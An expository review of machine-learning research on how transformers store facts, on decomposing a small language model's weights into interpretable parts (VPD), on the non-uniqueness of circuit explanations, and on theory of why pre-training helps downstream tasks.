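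Training produced a similar solution. With 4,096 subjects, 128 dimensions were enough for up to 16 relations, far fewer than the 1,153 in the theorem. With the subject embeddings frozen at random values, the model needed at least 512 dimensions for 16 relations. Another experiment used eight relations and varied the number of subjects, N, from 128 to 32,768. The required dimension grew with the logarithm of N when the embeddings were trained. With frozen embeddings, it grew in proportion to N if the MLP's width was fixed, and to √N if the width grew with the dimension.

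Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether the trained MLP merely selects by freezing it and inventing new random facts. They had already fitted linear maps that read each answer from a subject's embedding. They solved these maps backwards to compute new subject embeddings that encoded the new facts. With these embeddings, the model reached substantial accuracy on the new facts without further training. The same procedure gave accuracy close to chance in models trained with frozen random embeddings.

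This experiment is nearly the reverse of the one by Garcia and colleagues, who kept the embeddings fixed and changed the facts by replacing the MLP. Both experiments worked, so where a small transformer stores its facts depends partly on which parameters training can change.

The two kinds of storage also lead to different mistakes. Ravfogel and colleagues trained models that were too small to store all their facts. In a model with learned embeddings and 59% accuracy, 84% of the errors were answers to a different question about the same subject, as if the model had given France's currency instead of its capital. In a model with frozen embeddings and 55% accuracy, the share was 39%. Similar errors in a large model could hint at how it stores facts, but this confusion is easier to avoid outside the experiment because real relations usually have different types of answer, while all relations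 in the experiment share one list of answers.

### Questions with several steps

Storing the answers in the embeddings works less well for questions like "Who is the mother of the wife of x?" The embedding of x contains the code for the wife, but the code for her mother is in the wife's embedding, which the model has not looked up.

Ravfogel and colleagues proved a lower bound for questions with k steps that the model must answer at once. Let D be the number of bits in one embedding and B the number of bits in all the attention and MLP weights. To answer every question correctly, B must be at least the larger of two quantities, minus RD:

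(R − 1)N log₂(N/e) − ND

p(Rᵏ(log₂N − 1) − D), where p is N/(2R²ᵏ) rounded down

The first is roughly the information in all the facts minus what fits in the embeddings. The second comes from the number of possible chains, since each subject starts Rᵏ different k-step questions. The answers that do not fit in the subject's embedding must come from the other weights. The factor p counts subjects whose chains do not overlap.

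With about a billion subjects (2³⁰), four relations and two-step questions, an embedding just large enough to hold a subject's four direct answers has 4 × 30 = 120 bits. The second quantity is then 2²¹ × (16 × 29 − 120), so the attention and MLP weights must hold at least 720 million bits. Larger embeddings could reduce this requirement, but removing it would take room for all 16 two-step answers, and the count of such answers grows exponentially with the number of steps, k.

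Chain-of-thought avoids the problem. If the model first writes the wife's name, that name becomes a new input token, and the model looks up its embedding, which contains the code for her mother. Each step is then a one-step question. The table compares the sizes, leaving out constant factors.

| Construction | Layers | Embedding dimension | MLP width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers at once, facts in the MLPs | k | k + log N + log R | NR |
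| Answers at once, facts in the embeddings | k | Rᵏ log N + k | Rᵏ log N |
| Chain-of-thought | 1 | R log N + k | R log N |

In an experiment with 2,048 subjects, one-layer models that learned to write out each intermediate answer were almost perfect on questions with up to four steps and 16 relations. Models that answered directly did much worse as the number of steps and relations grew. The comparison is somewhat unfair because these models also had only one layer, while the constructions that answer directly use k layers.

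Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that their result could help explain why thinking improves factual recall in large models. It can explain only part of the improvement, because thinking also helps with simple questions about a single fact, for which the theorem predicts no advantage.

### Counting the embedding table

Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, found the same logarithmic growth with a more thorough search. They trained one-layer GPT-2-style models on random facts with three relations and looked for the smallest embedding dimension, or width, at which a model memorized every fact. Each model could see the facts up to 40,000 times, and an automated search tuned the training settings for each number of facts. For K between 45 and 49,920, the best fit was

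d = 2.756 ln(K + 80.6) − 10.09

The number of facts a model can memorize grows exponentially with its width. A statistical test rejected the power laws that were tried.

Every entity in these experiments has its own token, and therefore its own row in the embedding table. More facts mean more entities, so the number of embedding parameters grows with the number of facts. This result therefore need not contradict the evidence that capacity is proportional to the number of parameters. The table below gives the parameter counts for four of the models.

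| Facts | Width | Attention and MLP parameters | Embedding parameters | Bits per attention or MLP parameter | Bits per parameter overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 4 | 252 | 132 | 1.8 | 1.15 |
| 780 | 9 | 1,107 | 2,367 | 5.7 | 1.80 |
| 12,480 | 16 | 3,312 | 66,608 | 45.3 | 2.15 |
| 49,920 | 19 | 4,617 | 316,217 | 151.6 | 2.18 |

The largest set of facts contains about 700,000 bits of information. The 4,617 attention and MLP parameters could not hold that much, because each would have to store over 150 bits. The embedding table has about 99% of the parameters, and when it is included, capacity levels off at about 2.2 bits per parameter, close to the 2 bits that Allen-Zhu and Li measured. As the number of facts grows, the width grows logarithmically, but the total number of parameters grows roughly in proportion.

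The construction by Ravfogel and colleagues leads to the same conclusion. With 4,096 subjects and eight relations, its embeddings contain 2.4 million numbers, or 72 for each of the 32,768 facts. Each number is 1 or −1, so it takes one bit. Each fact contains 12 bits of information, so the construction uses six times the minimum number of bits. Nichani and colleagues were able to leave the embeddings out of their lower bound only because they assumed that the embeddings contain no information about the facts.

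Basareh and colleagues also kept the number of facts at 9,216 and varied the number of entities. With 9,216 entities and one relation, a width of 6 was enough, and the embedding table contained 99% of the parameters. With 96 entities and 96 relations, the model needed a width of 45, and the table contained only 26%. The overall capacity, calculated from these figures, changes little, from 2.2 to 1.8 bits per parameter, so the other weights must store more of the facts when the table is small.

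They attribute the difference from earlier results mainly to better training. When they tuned only the learning rate and batch size, the required width grew roughly as K^0.75, much faster than a logarithm. But the parameter counts show that even with better training, total capacity grew no faster than the number of parameters.

Tuning also affected whether the models could exploit patterns. In one type of fact set, every relation was symmetric, like "is a sibling of", so half of the facts followed from the other half. With full tuning and at least 360 facts, models could store these sets at a smaller width than random sets. With limited tuning, they needed the same width for both. Incomplete tuning may also partly explain why Lu and colleagues found no saving when they stored facts in both directions, though their relations were not symmetric.

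### From small transformers to large ones

All of these theorems concern transformers much simpler than a real language model. Most of the constructions have one layer, and the facts are random. Most importantly, each entity is a single token. A large language model has a fixed vocabulary and builds most names from several tokens, so its embedding table has no row for Angela Merkel in which to store her mother tongue. That table also holds only a tiny fraction of the parameters in a model such as GPT-3.

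A large model could still use a version of the same mechanism by selecting from the enriched vector that Geva and colleagues found at the subject's last token. The early layers would then need to store the facts, perhaps as associative memories. A model could therefore combine both kinds of storage.

Ravfogel and colleagues looked for signs of this in existing models by training linear probes to predict the output vector of an answer's first token from the activations for the subject. On facts the models knew, the probes ranked the right token first 53–55% of the time in two Llama models and one Qwen model. Always choosing the most common answer would have scored 14–18%. The probes worked best about three quarters of the way through the network and much less well on the input embeddings, which fits the idea that the layers add the facts. But they did not intervene in these models, so they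 did not test whether the models select answers as the theory describes.

The evidence from large models is weaker still for MLPs as associative memories. Garcia and colleagues took the vectors that enter and leave an MLP in the middle of Qwen3-0.6B and used them as keys and values for their own construction. The number of parameters it needed still grew as K log K. This suggests that the theory holds for realistic vectors, but the experiment did not test whether Qwen's own MLP works this way.

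Some engineers deliberately build lookup tables into large models. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes Engram, a module from the Chinese company DeepSeek and Peking University. At certain layers, Engram uses the last few tokens to find rows in a large table of learned vectors, so a name made of several tokens can have its own entries. A gate compares these vectors with the residual stream and scales them down if they do not fit the context. Engram then adds the result to the stream.

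The researchers compared models with the same number of parameters and the same amount of computation. In the best ones, the table held 20–25% of the parameters that are inactive for any given token, and a mixture of experts held the rest. A 27-billion-parameter model with Engram scored 3.4 points higher than one without it on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 5.0 points higher on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks. The larger gain in reasoning suggests that the table does more than store facts. Cheng and colleagues argue that with the table, the early layers don't have to piece together common names and phrases.

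A table like this also adds little delay, because the input tokens alone determine which rows the model needs, and the system can fetch them in advance. Keeping a table with 100 billion parameters in a computer's ordinary memory instead of on its AI chips slowed the model by less than 3%.

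## Splitting a small language model's weights into parts

Theorems about small transformers can show how weights might store facts, but no one knows in advance what any of the weights do in a language model trained on ordinary text. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, tried to find out by splitting a model's weight matrices into thousands of simpler ones, each needed for only some inputs. They trained the model, which has four layers and 67 million parameters, on the Pile, a large public collection of text. Many of the parts have recognisable roles. But the model predicts text noticeably worse when it runs only on the parts marked as necessary, and other ways of splitting the weights may fit equally well.

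### From activations to parameters

Most attempts to break a model into parts start from its activations. A transcoder, for example, is a separate, wider network that learns to imitate an MLP while keeping only a few of its own units active at a time. These units are often easier to interpret than the MLP's neurons, but they don't correspond to particular weights in the MLP, so a researcher who finds a unit for emoticons still doesn't know which weights to change. The transcoder may also reach the same output through a different computation from the MLP's.

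Another problem is feature splitting, in which a transcoder with more units tends to replace one general unit with several narrow ones. In the extreme, it could have one unit for every training example, which would reveal nothing about how the model works.

In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) proposed splitting the parameters instead. They argued that if a model stores the knowledge that the sky is blue, one direction in the space of all its parameters should implement this knowledge, even if it involves many layers. Removing that direction should matter only when the model uses the fact. But each part was as large as the whole model, so they could apply the method only to toy models. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) used much smaller parts and tested them by random ablation, again on toy models. *Decomposition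 of Small Transformer Models* (2025) adapted this method to text, where a word can matter in one position and not in another, like "bank" in "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager". The 2026 method, VPD (adversarial parameter decomposition), adds ablations chosen to do as much damage as possible.

### How the method splits a matrix

VPD writes each weight matrix as a sum:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

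Each term uvᵀ, called a subcomponent, is a rank-one matrix, like the change ROME makes to edit a fact. Given an input x, the subcomponent adds (v · x)u to the output, so v works like a key and u like the value stored with it. Δ is a small remainder that makes the sum exact. A matrix can have more subcomponents than it has rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

Any matrix can be split into a sum of parts in infinitely many ways. The 2 × 2 identity matrix is the sum of (1, 0)(1, 0)ᵀ and (0, 1)(0, 1)ᵀ, a split along the axes, and also of ½(1, 1)(1, 1)ᵀ and ½(1, −1)(1, −1)ᵀ, a split along the diagonals. If every input is either (1, 0) or (0, 1), the axis split needs only one part per input, while the diagonal split needs both. VPD is designed to find splits that need few parts per input, so it would produce the axis split here.

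To determine which parts an input needs, the researchers trained a second transformer together with the subcomponents. It reads the model's activations and gives each subcomponent an importance g between 0 and 1 at each token. An importance of 1 means that the subcomponent has to stay. An importance of 0 means that removing it, fully or partly, should make no difference. The method tests these predictions by multiplying each subcomponent by

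m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is any number from 0 to 1. If g = 1, then m = 1 and the subcomponent stays at full strength. If g = 0, then m = r, so it can have any strength at all. Whatever the values of r, the model should give nearly the same probabilities for the next token as before.

Training minimises a weighted sum of five terms:

- the change in the model's output when the values of r are random
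- the change in its output when an optimiser has chosen the values of r to make this change as large as possible
- the sum of gᵖ over all subcomponents, averaged over tokens, which keeps the number of important subcomponents low
- a penalty on subcomponents that are important for many tokens
- the squared size of the remainder Δ.

The first two terms measure the change as a KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. In the third term, the exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, so the term comes closer to counting the subcomponents with importance above zero.

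The fourth term is there because a single rank-one matrix can do two unrelated jobs, for example one when v · x is positive and another when it is negative. If g is always 0 or 1, a subcomponent that is important for n tokens in a batch adds n log₂(1 + n) to this penalty, before averaging. One subcomponent that is important for 500 tokens adds about 4,480, while two that are important for 250 each add about 3,990 together, so the penalty favours splitting the two jobs between subcomponents.

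### Why removing everything at once is too weak a test

VPD tests whether the output stays the same when the supposedly unimportant subcomponents are removed all together, partially, and in other combinations. Only removing them all together would miss subcomponents that cancel out. Suppose one subcomponent adds 5 to the score of "Paris" and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so both would pass as unimportant, although removing either one alone changes the score by 5. Because VPD also tries the other removals, it has to treat both as important.

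A decomposition could pass the simpler test even if it had nothing to do with how the model works. Bushnaq and colleagues imagine one part for each training example, built only to give the right output for that example. Running the model on that part alone would reproduce the output perfectly. VPD rules this out because switching some of the other examples' parts back on would ruin the output.

The researchers call a decomposition mechanistically faithful if the important parts are enough to produce the model's output, whichever other parts are present. This property would let researchers combine explanations. If one set of parts explains the output on one prompt and a second set explains the output on another, the two sets together should still work for both.

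Thousands of parts have too many combinations to check, and a random sample rarely includes the worst ones, so VPD also searches for harmful combinations.

### Ten thousand parts and a higher loss

Bushnaq and colleagues split 24 matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 were in use by the end of training. On average, 205 were important at each token, about 2% of those in use. The decomposition leaves out the embedding table, which holds more than half of the model's 67 million parameters. If the model stores facts there, as some small transformers do, VPD will not find them.

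The table shows how well the model predicts new text with different subcomponents in place, all without the remainder Δ. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct next token. The last column shows the percentage of pre-training compute the original model had used when it reached the same loss.

| Version of the model | Loss | Pre-training compute recovered (%) |
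|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100 |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4 |
| Unimportant subcomponents at random strengths | 2.84 | 26.9 |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8 |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0 |

A loss of 2.71 corresponds to a typical probability of 6.7% for the correct token, and a loss of 3.02 to 4.9%. This drop is significant because most of a model's training goes into small improvements. Even the rise from 2.71 to 2.72 cancels the benefit of 18% of the training compute. The researchers cite a sparse autoencoder that recovered 10% of the training compute when it replaced a single layer of GPT-4, but the two models are too different for the comparison to be very informative.

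The importance network also has information that the model lacks when it predicts a token, because the network's input includes the activations of every layer and of later tokens in the text. Its choice of subcomponents could therefore reveal information about the right output. Varying the other subcomponents limits this but may not prevent it entirely.

The 10,000 subcomponents are unlikely to correspond to single facts. At 2 bits per parameter, the 28 million weights in the decomposed matrices could hold about 6 million founding years. Even if this model stores only a hundredth as many facts, it has several times more facts than subcomponents in use. Rare facts may also be missing from the decomposition. VPD counts a subcomponent as unused if its average importance is below one in a million, and omitting many rare facts would hardly change the average loss. The paper has no test of factual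 recall that could settle this.

### How much robustness is enough

The decomposition fails under an extended search for harmful ablations. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 optimisation steps, 3.8 after 80 and 40.2 after 320. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8, so after 320 steps the ablated model was far worse than uniform guessing. The search changed only subcomponents that the method had marked as mostly or wholly unimportant.

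Bushnaq and colleagues reply that complete robustness to ablation is not the goal. In a network that uses superposition, circuits that an input doesn't need still add a little noise. Suppose 100 such circuits each change a token's score by 0.1, half of them upwards and half downwards, so their effects cancel out. An optimiser can raise the score by 5 by removing only the 50 that lower it. These circuits are normally unimportant, and they matter here only because the ablation was carefully selected.

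Some failures are therefore acceptable, but probably not all of these. The researchers anticipated the problem and made the optimiser use the same ablations for all 128 text sequences in a batch, so it couldn't tailor them to the noise in one sequence. They acknowledge that their decomposition is less robust than they would like. They are unsure how much robustness is enough, and suggest considering which ablations people would realistically make when studying or editing a model.

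### How the model predicts "her"

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The researchers searched for the subcomponents needed for this one prediction, again using random and adversarial ablation. They found 150 and estimated how strongly each influences the others.

The two strongest routes to "her" are easy to interpret. One starts at "princess", where subcomponents in the first layer's MLP respond to words associated with women, among other things. Attention in the last layer then carries this information to "lost". Removing the last subcomponent on this route changes the model's top prediction to "his". The other route starts at "lost", where the third layer's MLP responds to verbs and makes a pronoun more likely.

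The route from "princess" runs from early MLPs to later attention, which fits the usual account of factual recall. However, this is only one example, and the attribute is a common association rather than a specific fact.

When the researchers repeated the search without random or adversarial ablation, only six subcomponents were enough. These lie almost exactly on the same two routes and give "her" a probability of 0.895, well above the original model's. They also produce "her" after "The lady lost". These results do not show that the six explain the prediction, because the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005 when an optimiser could choose the strengths of the other subcomponents. With the larger set of 150, it fell only to 0.443.

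Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the six subcomponents are enough to promote "her" but not to suppress other computations that favour different words. They suspect that much of the earlier research on circuits has the same weakness, because it tested circuits by removing everything else at once. The same criticism may apply to the task-specific masks of Elhelo and colleagues, who removed or restored all the selected parts together.

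After "The prince lost", the model predicts "his", and 95 of the 150 subcomponents appear again at the same positions. The simpler search found six subcomponents for this prompt too. Using these six on the princess prompt makes the model predict "his", which suggests that the model defaults to male pronouns.

### Editing one part by hand

If a subcomponent has a single clear role, changing it should change one behaviour and little else. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on a subcomponent in the third layer's MLP that responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but much less to colons elsewhere. They changed it so that the model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face, ":o".

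The edit keeps the vector v, which recognises the start of an emoticon, and replaces u with a vector that raises the score of "o":

W′ = W − (u + αe)vᵀ

Here e is a unit vector in the direction of "o" in the unembedding matrix, and α sets the strength of the edit. The new term has a minus sign to cancel the negative sign of v · x at the start of an emoticon. Unlike ROME, this edit requires no optimisation once the decomposition exists.

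The edit made "o" much more likely after the start of an emoticon, but it also changed other predictions. The researchers compared these side effects with those of LoRA, a fine-tuning method that learns a low-rank change to a matrix. They trained LoRA to produce the same behaviour while changing other predictions as little as possible. With 10 training examples, LoRA had smaller side effects than the manual edit within 20 tokens of an emoticon, but larger ones in other text. With 947 examples, it had smaller side effects in both.

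The manual edit shows that the subcomponent gives useful control over emoticons, but the researchers acknowledge that they picked a task that suited their method. A successful edit also doesn't prove that the original behaviour depended on the edited weights, as Hase and colleagues found with ROME. The model had several other subcomponents that respond to emoticons.

### Transcoders under the same training objective

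The researchers replaced all four MLPs with simplified versions from either VPD or transcoders, each trained in its usual way. For the same number of active parts, VPD's version raised the loss less than the transcoders did, under three different ways of counting the parts.

The comparison was uneven, however, because VPD trains on the model's final output, while transcoders usually learn to reproduce each layer's activations. When the researchers trained transcoders on the final output too, VPD no longer had a consistent advantage, and the result depended on whether each transcoder received the original model's activations or activations that already contained errors from earlier transcoders.

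| Method | Rise in loss with original activations | Rise in loss with earlier errors included |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original activations | 0.18 at best | 2.9–3.5 |
| Transcoders trained with earlier errors included | 1.6–2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| VPD | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

The best transcoders matched or beat VPD in the condition they were trained for but failed badly in the other. Bushnaq and colleagues infer that these transcoders had learned to compensate for a particular pattern of errors instead of imitating what each MLP does. VPD was more stable because it always uses parts of the original matrices. But its training also included many kinds of partial ablation, whereas each transcoder was trained in only one condition, so transcoders trained in a mixture of conditions might be more stable too.

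VPD's clearest advantage is that it largely avoids feature splitting. It used between 6,500 and 7,000 subcomponents (by a slightly different definition of use) as the number available ranged from half to four times the usual number. Transcoders used nearly all their units, whether they had 4,000 or 32,000.

VPD's subcomponents were about as easy to interpret as the parts of ordinary transcoders, once the researchers ignored importances below 0.1. They tested this by giving a language model several texts that activate a part and one that does not, and asking it to find the odd one out.

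### Many explanations for one network

Even a perfect score on every test would not show that a decomposition is the only correct one. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) showed this in networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network could do this by checking that at least one input is true but not both, or by checking separately whether only the first is true and whether only the second is true.

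The researchers removed parts of the network in every possible combination and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. They found an average of 536 ways to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logic gates. In a separate test, they started from two possible algorithms and looked for neurons that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps, even when they intervened on those neurons. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

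Widening the network's hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number but didn't make the explanation unique. Choosing the smallest circuit didn't either, because several circuits could tie for smallest.

Later results on language models are mixed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found circuits with different structures but interchangeable functions in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) also found different circuits by varying reasonable choices in the analysis, but these were not interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found, in three families of language models, that alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it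 was high.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect several circuits. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that a task can have several circuits that overlap little and each reproduce the model's behaviour. A large model has so many possible subsets of connections that some will produce nearly the same output by coincidence. If the correct answer scores clearly higher than the alternatives, the small differences between these outputs do not change which answer ranks first.

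VPD's criteria are stricter than those in most of this work. Its parts must add up to the original weights, and they must keep working when other parts are partly present. This should rule out many circuits that work only by coincidence, but more than one decomposition may still meet the criteria. In the identity matrix example, the axis split was better only because each input used one axis at a time. If every input used both axes, both splits would need two parts, so the number of parts would give no reason to prefer either. A comment in the LessWrong discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* makes a similar point, that the method would struggle to separate circuits that are active on every token or always active together.

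Bushnaq and colleagues tested consistency by running VPD several times from different random starting points. They matched each vector with its closest counterpart in another run and measured the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction. The average rose from 0.13 before training to 0.52 for the vectors v and 0.48 for the vectors u, and from 0.01 to 0.28 for whole subcomponents. The runs were far more similar than expected by chance, but they didn't produce the same parts. Transcoders trained on the final output scored slightly lower than VPD's vectors, at 0.35–0.44, while those trained in the usual way scored 0.61–0.81.

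The runs may differ because many decompositions satisfy the criteria equally well, or only because training does not reliably find the best one. The averages don't show which explanation is right. Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that there is a single correct decomposition and suggest that there may be a whole space of equally faithful ones.

Méloux and colleagues note that an explanation can help predict or control a model without being the only valid one. An edit that works is still useful even if another decomposition would have suggested a different edit. But to say that a model stores a fact in a particular part, we would need to know that other equally good decompositions do not place it elsewhere.

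### What a larger model would require

The method takes a lot of computation even for a small model. Judging by its published dimensions, the importance network has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. It trained on 13 billion tokens, compared with 52 billion for the model. Training this network alone therefore took roughly twice as much computation as training the model. At the same ratio, a model with 8 billion parameters would need an importance network with more than 60 billion.

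The ratio may not have to stay the same. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) applied parameter decomposition to GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 8B using much smaller importance networks, with four or five layers and at most half the width. It trained on 2 billion tokens, with up to 36,864 components and an average of 32 active. The approach can therefore be applied to weights from much larger models, but a complete decomposition of a large model would also have to reproduce its output when all the layers are decomposed together, since errors in one layer affect the next.

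Bushnaq and colleagues expect splitting larger models to require better ways to predict importance and find harmful ablations. Interpreting the parts would also have to be automated. They already used a language model to label 10,000 subcomponents, but they traced the circuits by hand and sometimes found that the labels left out part of a subcomponent's role.

Decomposing the whole model may not always be necessary. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest using only text about a particular subject, which would reveal only the parts relevant to that subject. They also propose decomposing the difference between a model's weights before and after fine-tuning to find out what the fine-tuning changed.

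## Why learning to predict text helps with other tasks

Weights that predict text well can also help with other tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020) proved one reason for this in *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*. If a task resembles completing a sentence, a model with a low enough pre-training loss must produce numbers that a very simple classifier can use to solve it. The guarantee is far too loose to predict how well a real model will do, and later experiments showed that a low loss cannot be the whole explanation.

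### Easier training or better solutions

Well before large language models existed, researchers asked why pre-training helps. In *Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?*, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2010) compared two explanations. Pre-training might help optimization, so that later training fits its examples better. Or it might act as regularization, steering training towards solutions that work better on new examples, even if they fit the training examples no better.

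Researchers pre-trained small networks to reconstruct corrupted images without using labels, then trained them to recognise handwritten digits. They compared 400 of these networks with 400 that started from random weights. At the same training loss, the pre-trained networks had a lower loss on new images, which favours the explanation that pre-training acts as regularization. Pre-training made very small networks worse, which fits this explanation because a network with little capacity may use it for features that the later task doesn't need.

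Pre-training did more than give the weights a suitable size. When Erhan and colleagues redrew each weight independently from the distribution of pre-trained weights, two-layer networks had an error rate of 1.69%, compared with 1.77% from an ordinary random start and 1.37% from the real pre-trained weights.

These experiments show what kind of advantage pre-training gives, at least in small image networks, but not why predicting text should help a model judge reviews.

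### A film review as a sentence to complete

Saunshi and colleagues start by observing that many classification tasks can be turned into sentence completion. For example, we can classify a movie review by adding "This movie is" to the end and looking at the probabilities of the next word. Suppose the true probabilities after two reviews are as follows:

| Next word | Weight | After "I was sorry when it ended" | After "I left after an hour" |
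|---|---|---|---|
| great | 10 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| charming | 10 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| boring | −10 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| terrible | −10 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| any other word | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Score | | 0.6 | −0.4 |

The score is the sum of each probability times its weight, and a score above zero means a positive review. This rule is linear because it only multiplies by the weights and adds. The weights are as large as 10 because the four informative words have only 10% of the probability between them. After the first review, 80% of that 10% goes to favourable words and 20% to unfavourable ones, so the score is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

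To test the idea, Saunshi and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the outputs of the smallest GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters, without changing the model. They used a standard collection of reviews with 6,920 training examples.

| What the classifier receives | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy with "This movie is" added (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of ":)" and ":(" | 78.7 | 79.1 |
| Probabilities of up to 30 chosen tokens | 82.6 | 85.4 |
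| The model's last-layer vector (768 numbers) | 87.5 | 89.4 |
| Fine-tuning the whole model, for comparison | 91.4 | 92.3 |

A few next-word probabilities therefore contain much of the information needed. But a classifier that only counts words and word pairs in the review scores 80.9%, so the result from the two emoticons alone is not impressive. On a much larger labelled collection of news articles, a classifier that counts short word sequences scores 92.4%, compared with 90.7% for one that uses GPT-2's last-layer vector. Pre-training seems to help most when labelled examples are scarce.

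### The theorem and its proof

The theorem uses four quantities:

- ε is the model's excess loss, the gap between its average pre-training loss and the lowest loss that any model could reach. The lowest loss is above zero because no one can predict text perfectly.
- τ is the classification loss of a good linear rule when it receives the true next-word probabilities.
- B is the size of the largest weight in that rule.
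- γ measures how common the task's texts are in the pre-training data. If reviews like those in the task make up 0.1% of the data, γ is 0.001.

Saunshi and colleagues call a task natural if a rule with a small τ and a modest B exists. They proved that the best linear classifier on the model's own next-word probabilities satisfies

classification loss ≤ τ + √(2B²ε/γ)

The excess loss is under a square root, so halving the second term requires cutting the excess loss to a quarter of its value. The hinge loss, a common measure of classification loss, is 1 minus the score for a positive review and 1 plus the score for a negative one, or zero if the result is negative. A rule that gives every review a score of zero has a loss of 1, so a bound above 1 doesn't guarantee anything better than that rule.

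The first of the proof's three steps compares the score from the model's probabilities p with the score from the true probabilities p*. No weight is larger than B, so the scores differ by at most B times the sum of |p − p*| over all words.

Second, Pinsker's inequality bounds this sum by √(2 KL), where KL is the divergence of p from p*. For a single text, the KL divergence equals the model's excess loss on that text. The squared error in the score is therefore at most 2B² times the excess loss.

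The third step averages over the reviews. The excess loss averages ε over all the pre-training text, but in the worst case all of it falls on reviews, where the average could be as high as ε/γ. The mean squared error in the score is then at most 2B²ε/γ. The hinge loss never changes by more than the score does, so the classification loss can exceed τ by at most the square root of this bound, B√(2ε/γ).

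In this version, the classifier receives one number for every word in the vocabulary. A second theorem gives the same bound for a shorter vector, the average of the output embeddings of all possible next words, weighted by their probabilities. This theorem also requires the rule to give similar weights to words with similar embeddings.

In practice, people use the last-layer vector. Saunshi and colleagues had to assume that this vector and the average embedding are linearly related, with one a linear function of the other, to link the two. In GPT-2, the best linear fit left between 18% and 39% of the average embedding's squared length unexplained, depending on the texts. The theory also does not explain why the last-layer vector did better than the average embedding (87.5% against 83.3% on film reviews).

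### How loose the guarantee is

For three situations, the table shows the second term of the bound when a model's excess loss is 0.1, and how small the excess loss must be to bring that term down to 0.1.

| Situation | B | γ | Second term when ε = 0.1 | ε needed for 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informative words have 10% of the probability, and reviews are 0.1% of the text | 10 | 0.001 | 141 | 0.00000005 |
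| The same words, but all the text is reviews | 10 | 1 | 4.5 | 0.00005 |
| Every possible next word is informative, and all the text is reviews | 1 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.005 |

Only the last situation, which is unrealistic, gives a bound below 1. Even a 0.01 rise in loss was a significant drop in performance for the small model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, and the first row requires an excess loss 200,000 times smaller.

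The bound is loose because it allows for the worst case at every step, in which all the model's errors occur on reviews and fall on exactly the words that the rule relies on. Saunshi and colleagues also proved a tighter version that replaces γ with a measure of how the model's errors on reviews compare with its errors elsewhere. If the errors are similar, this measure is close to 1, as in the second row, but the bound in that row is still uninformative.

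The theorem is more useful as a guide to what should help. Adding "This movie is" to the end of a review lowers B by giving the informative words more of the probability, and it did raise GPT-2's accuracy. Saunshi and colleagues also trained a GPT-2 model from scratch on reviews. As its pre-training loss fell, its classification loss roughly followed a square-root curve, but this is a weak test because they could adjust three constants to fit the curve.

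### Where natural tasks might come from

The theorem assumes that the task is natural. Other researchers instead make an assumption about how the data arises and prove from it that the labels are recoverable.

Arora, Khandeparkar and colleagues (2019), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Unsupervised Representation Learning*, did this for contrastive learning. This method trains a model to give similar vectors to related items, such as neighbouring sentences, and different vectors to unrelated ones. They assumed that each related pair comes from one hidden class, such as "texts about dogs", and that the later task is to distinguish two of these classes. With unlimited data, they proved that

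average classification loss ≤ (contrastive loss − q) / (1 − q)

Here q is the probability that a supposedly unrelated item comes from the same class. With ten equally common classes, q is 0.1, so a contrastive loss of 0.3 guarantees a classification loss of at most 0.22.

The proof compares an item with the average vector of each class instead of single examples. Averaging never raises the loss, because the loss function is convex. When the two classes are the same, their averages are identical and the loss is 1, which accounts for the two q's. Such pairs can also keep the contrastive loss high and make the bound useless. Arora and colleagues found a case in which contrastive learning chooses features far worse than the best available, so the method is not guaranteed to come close to the best in general.

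*Why Do Pretrained Language Models Help in Downstream Tasks?* (Wei, Xie and Ma, 2022) studies language models under the assumption that a hidden Markov model generates the text. The Markov model moves at random between hidden states, and each state has its own probabilities for the next token. The downstream task's label depends on which hidden state the text probably started from.

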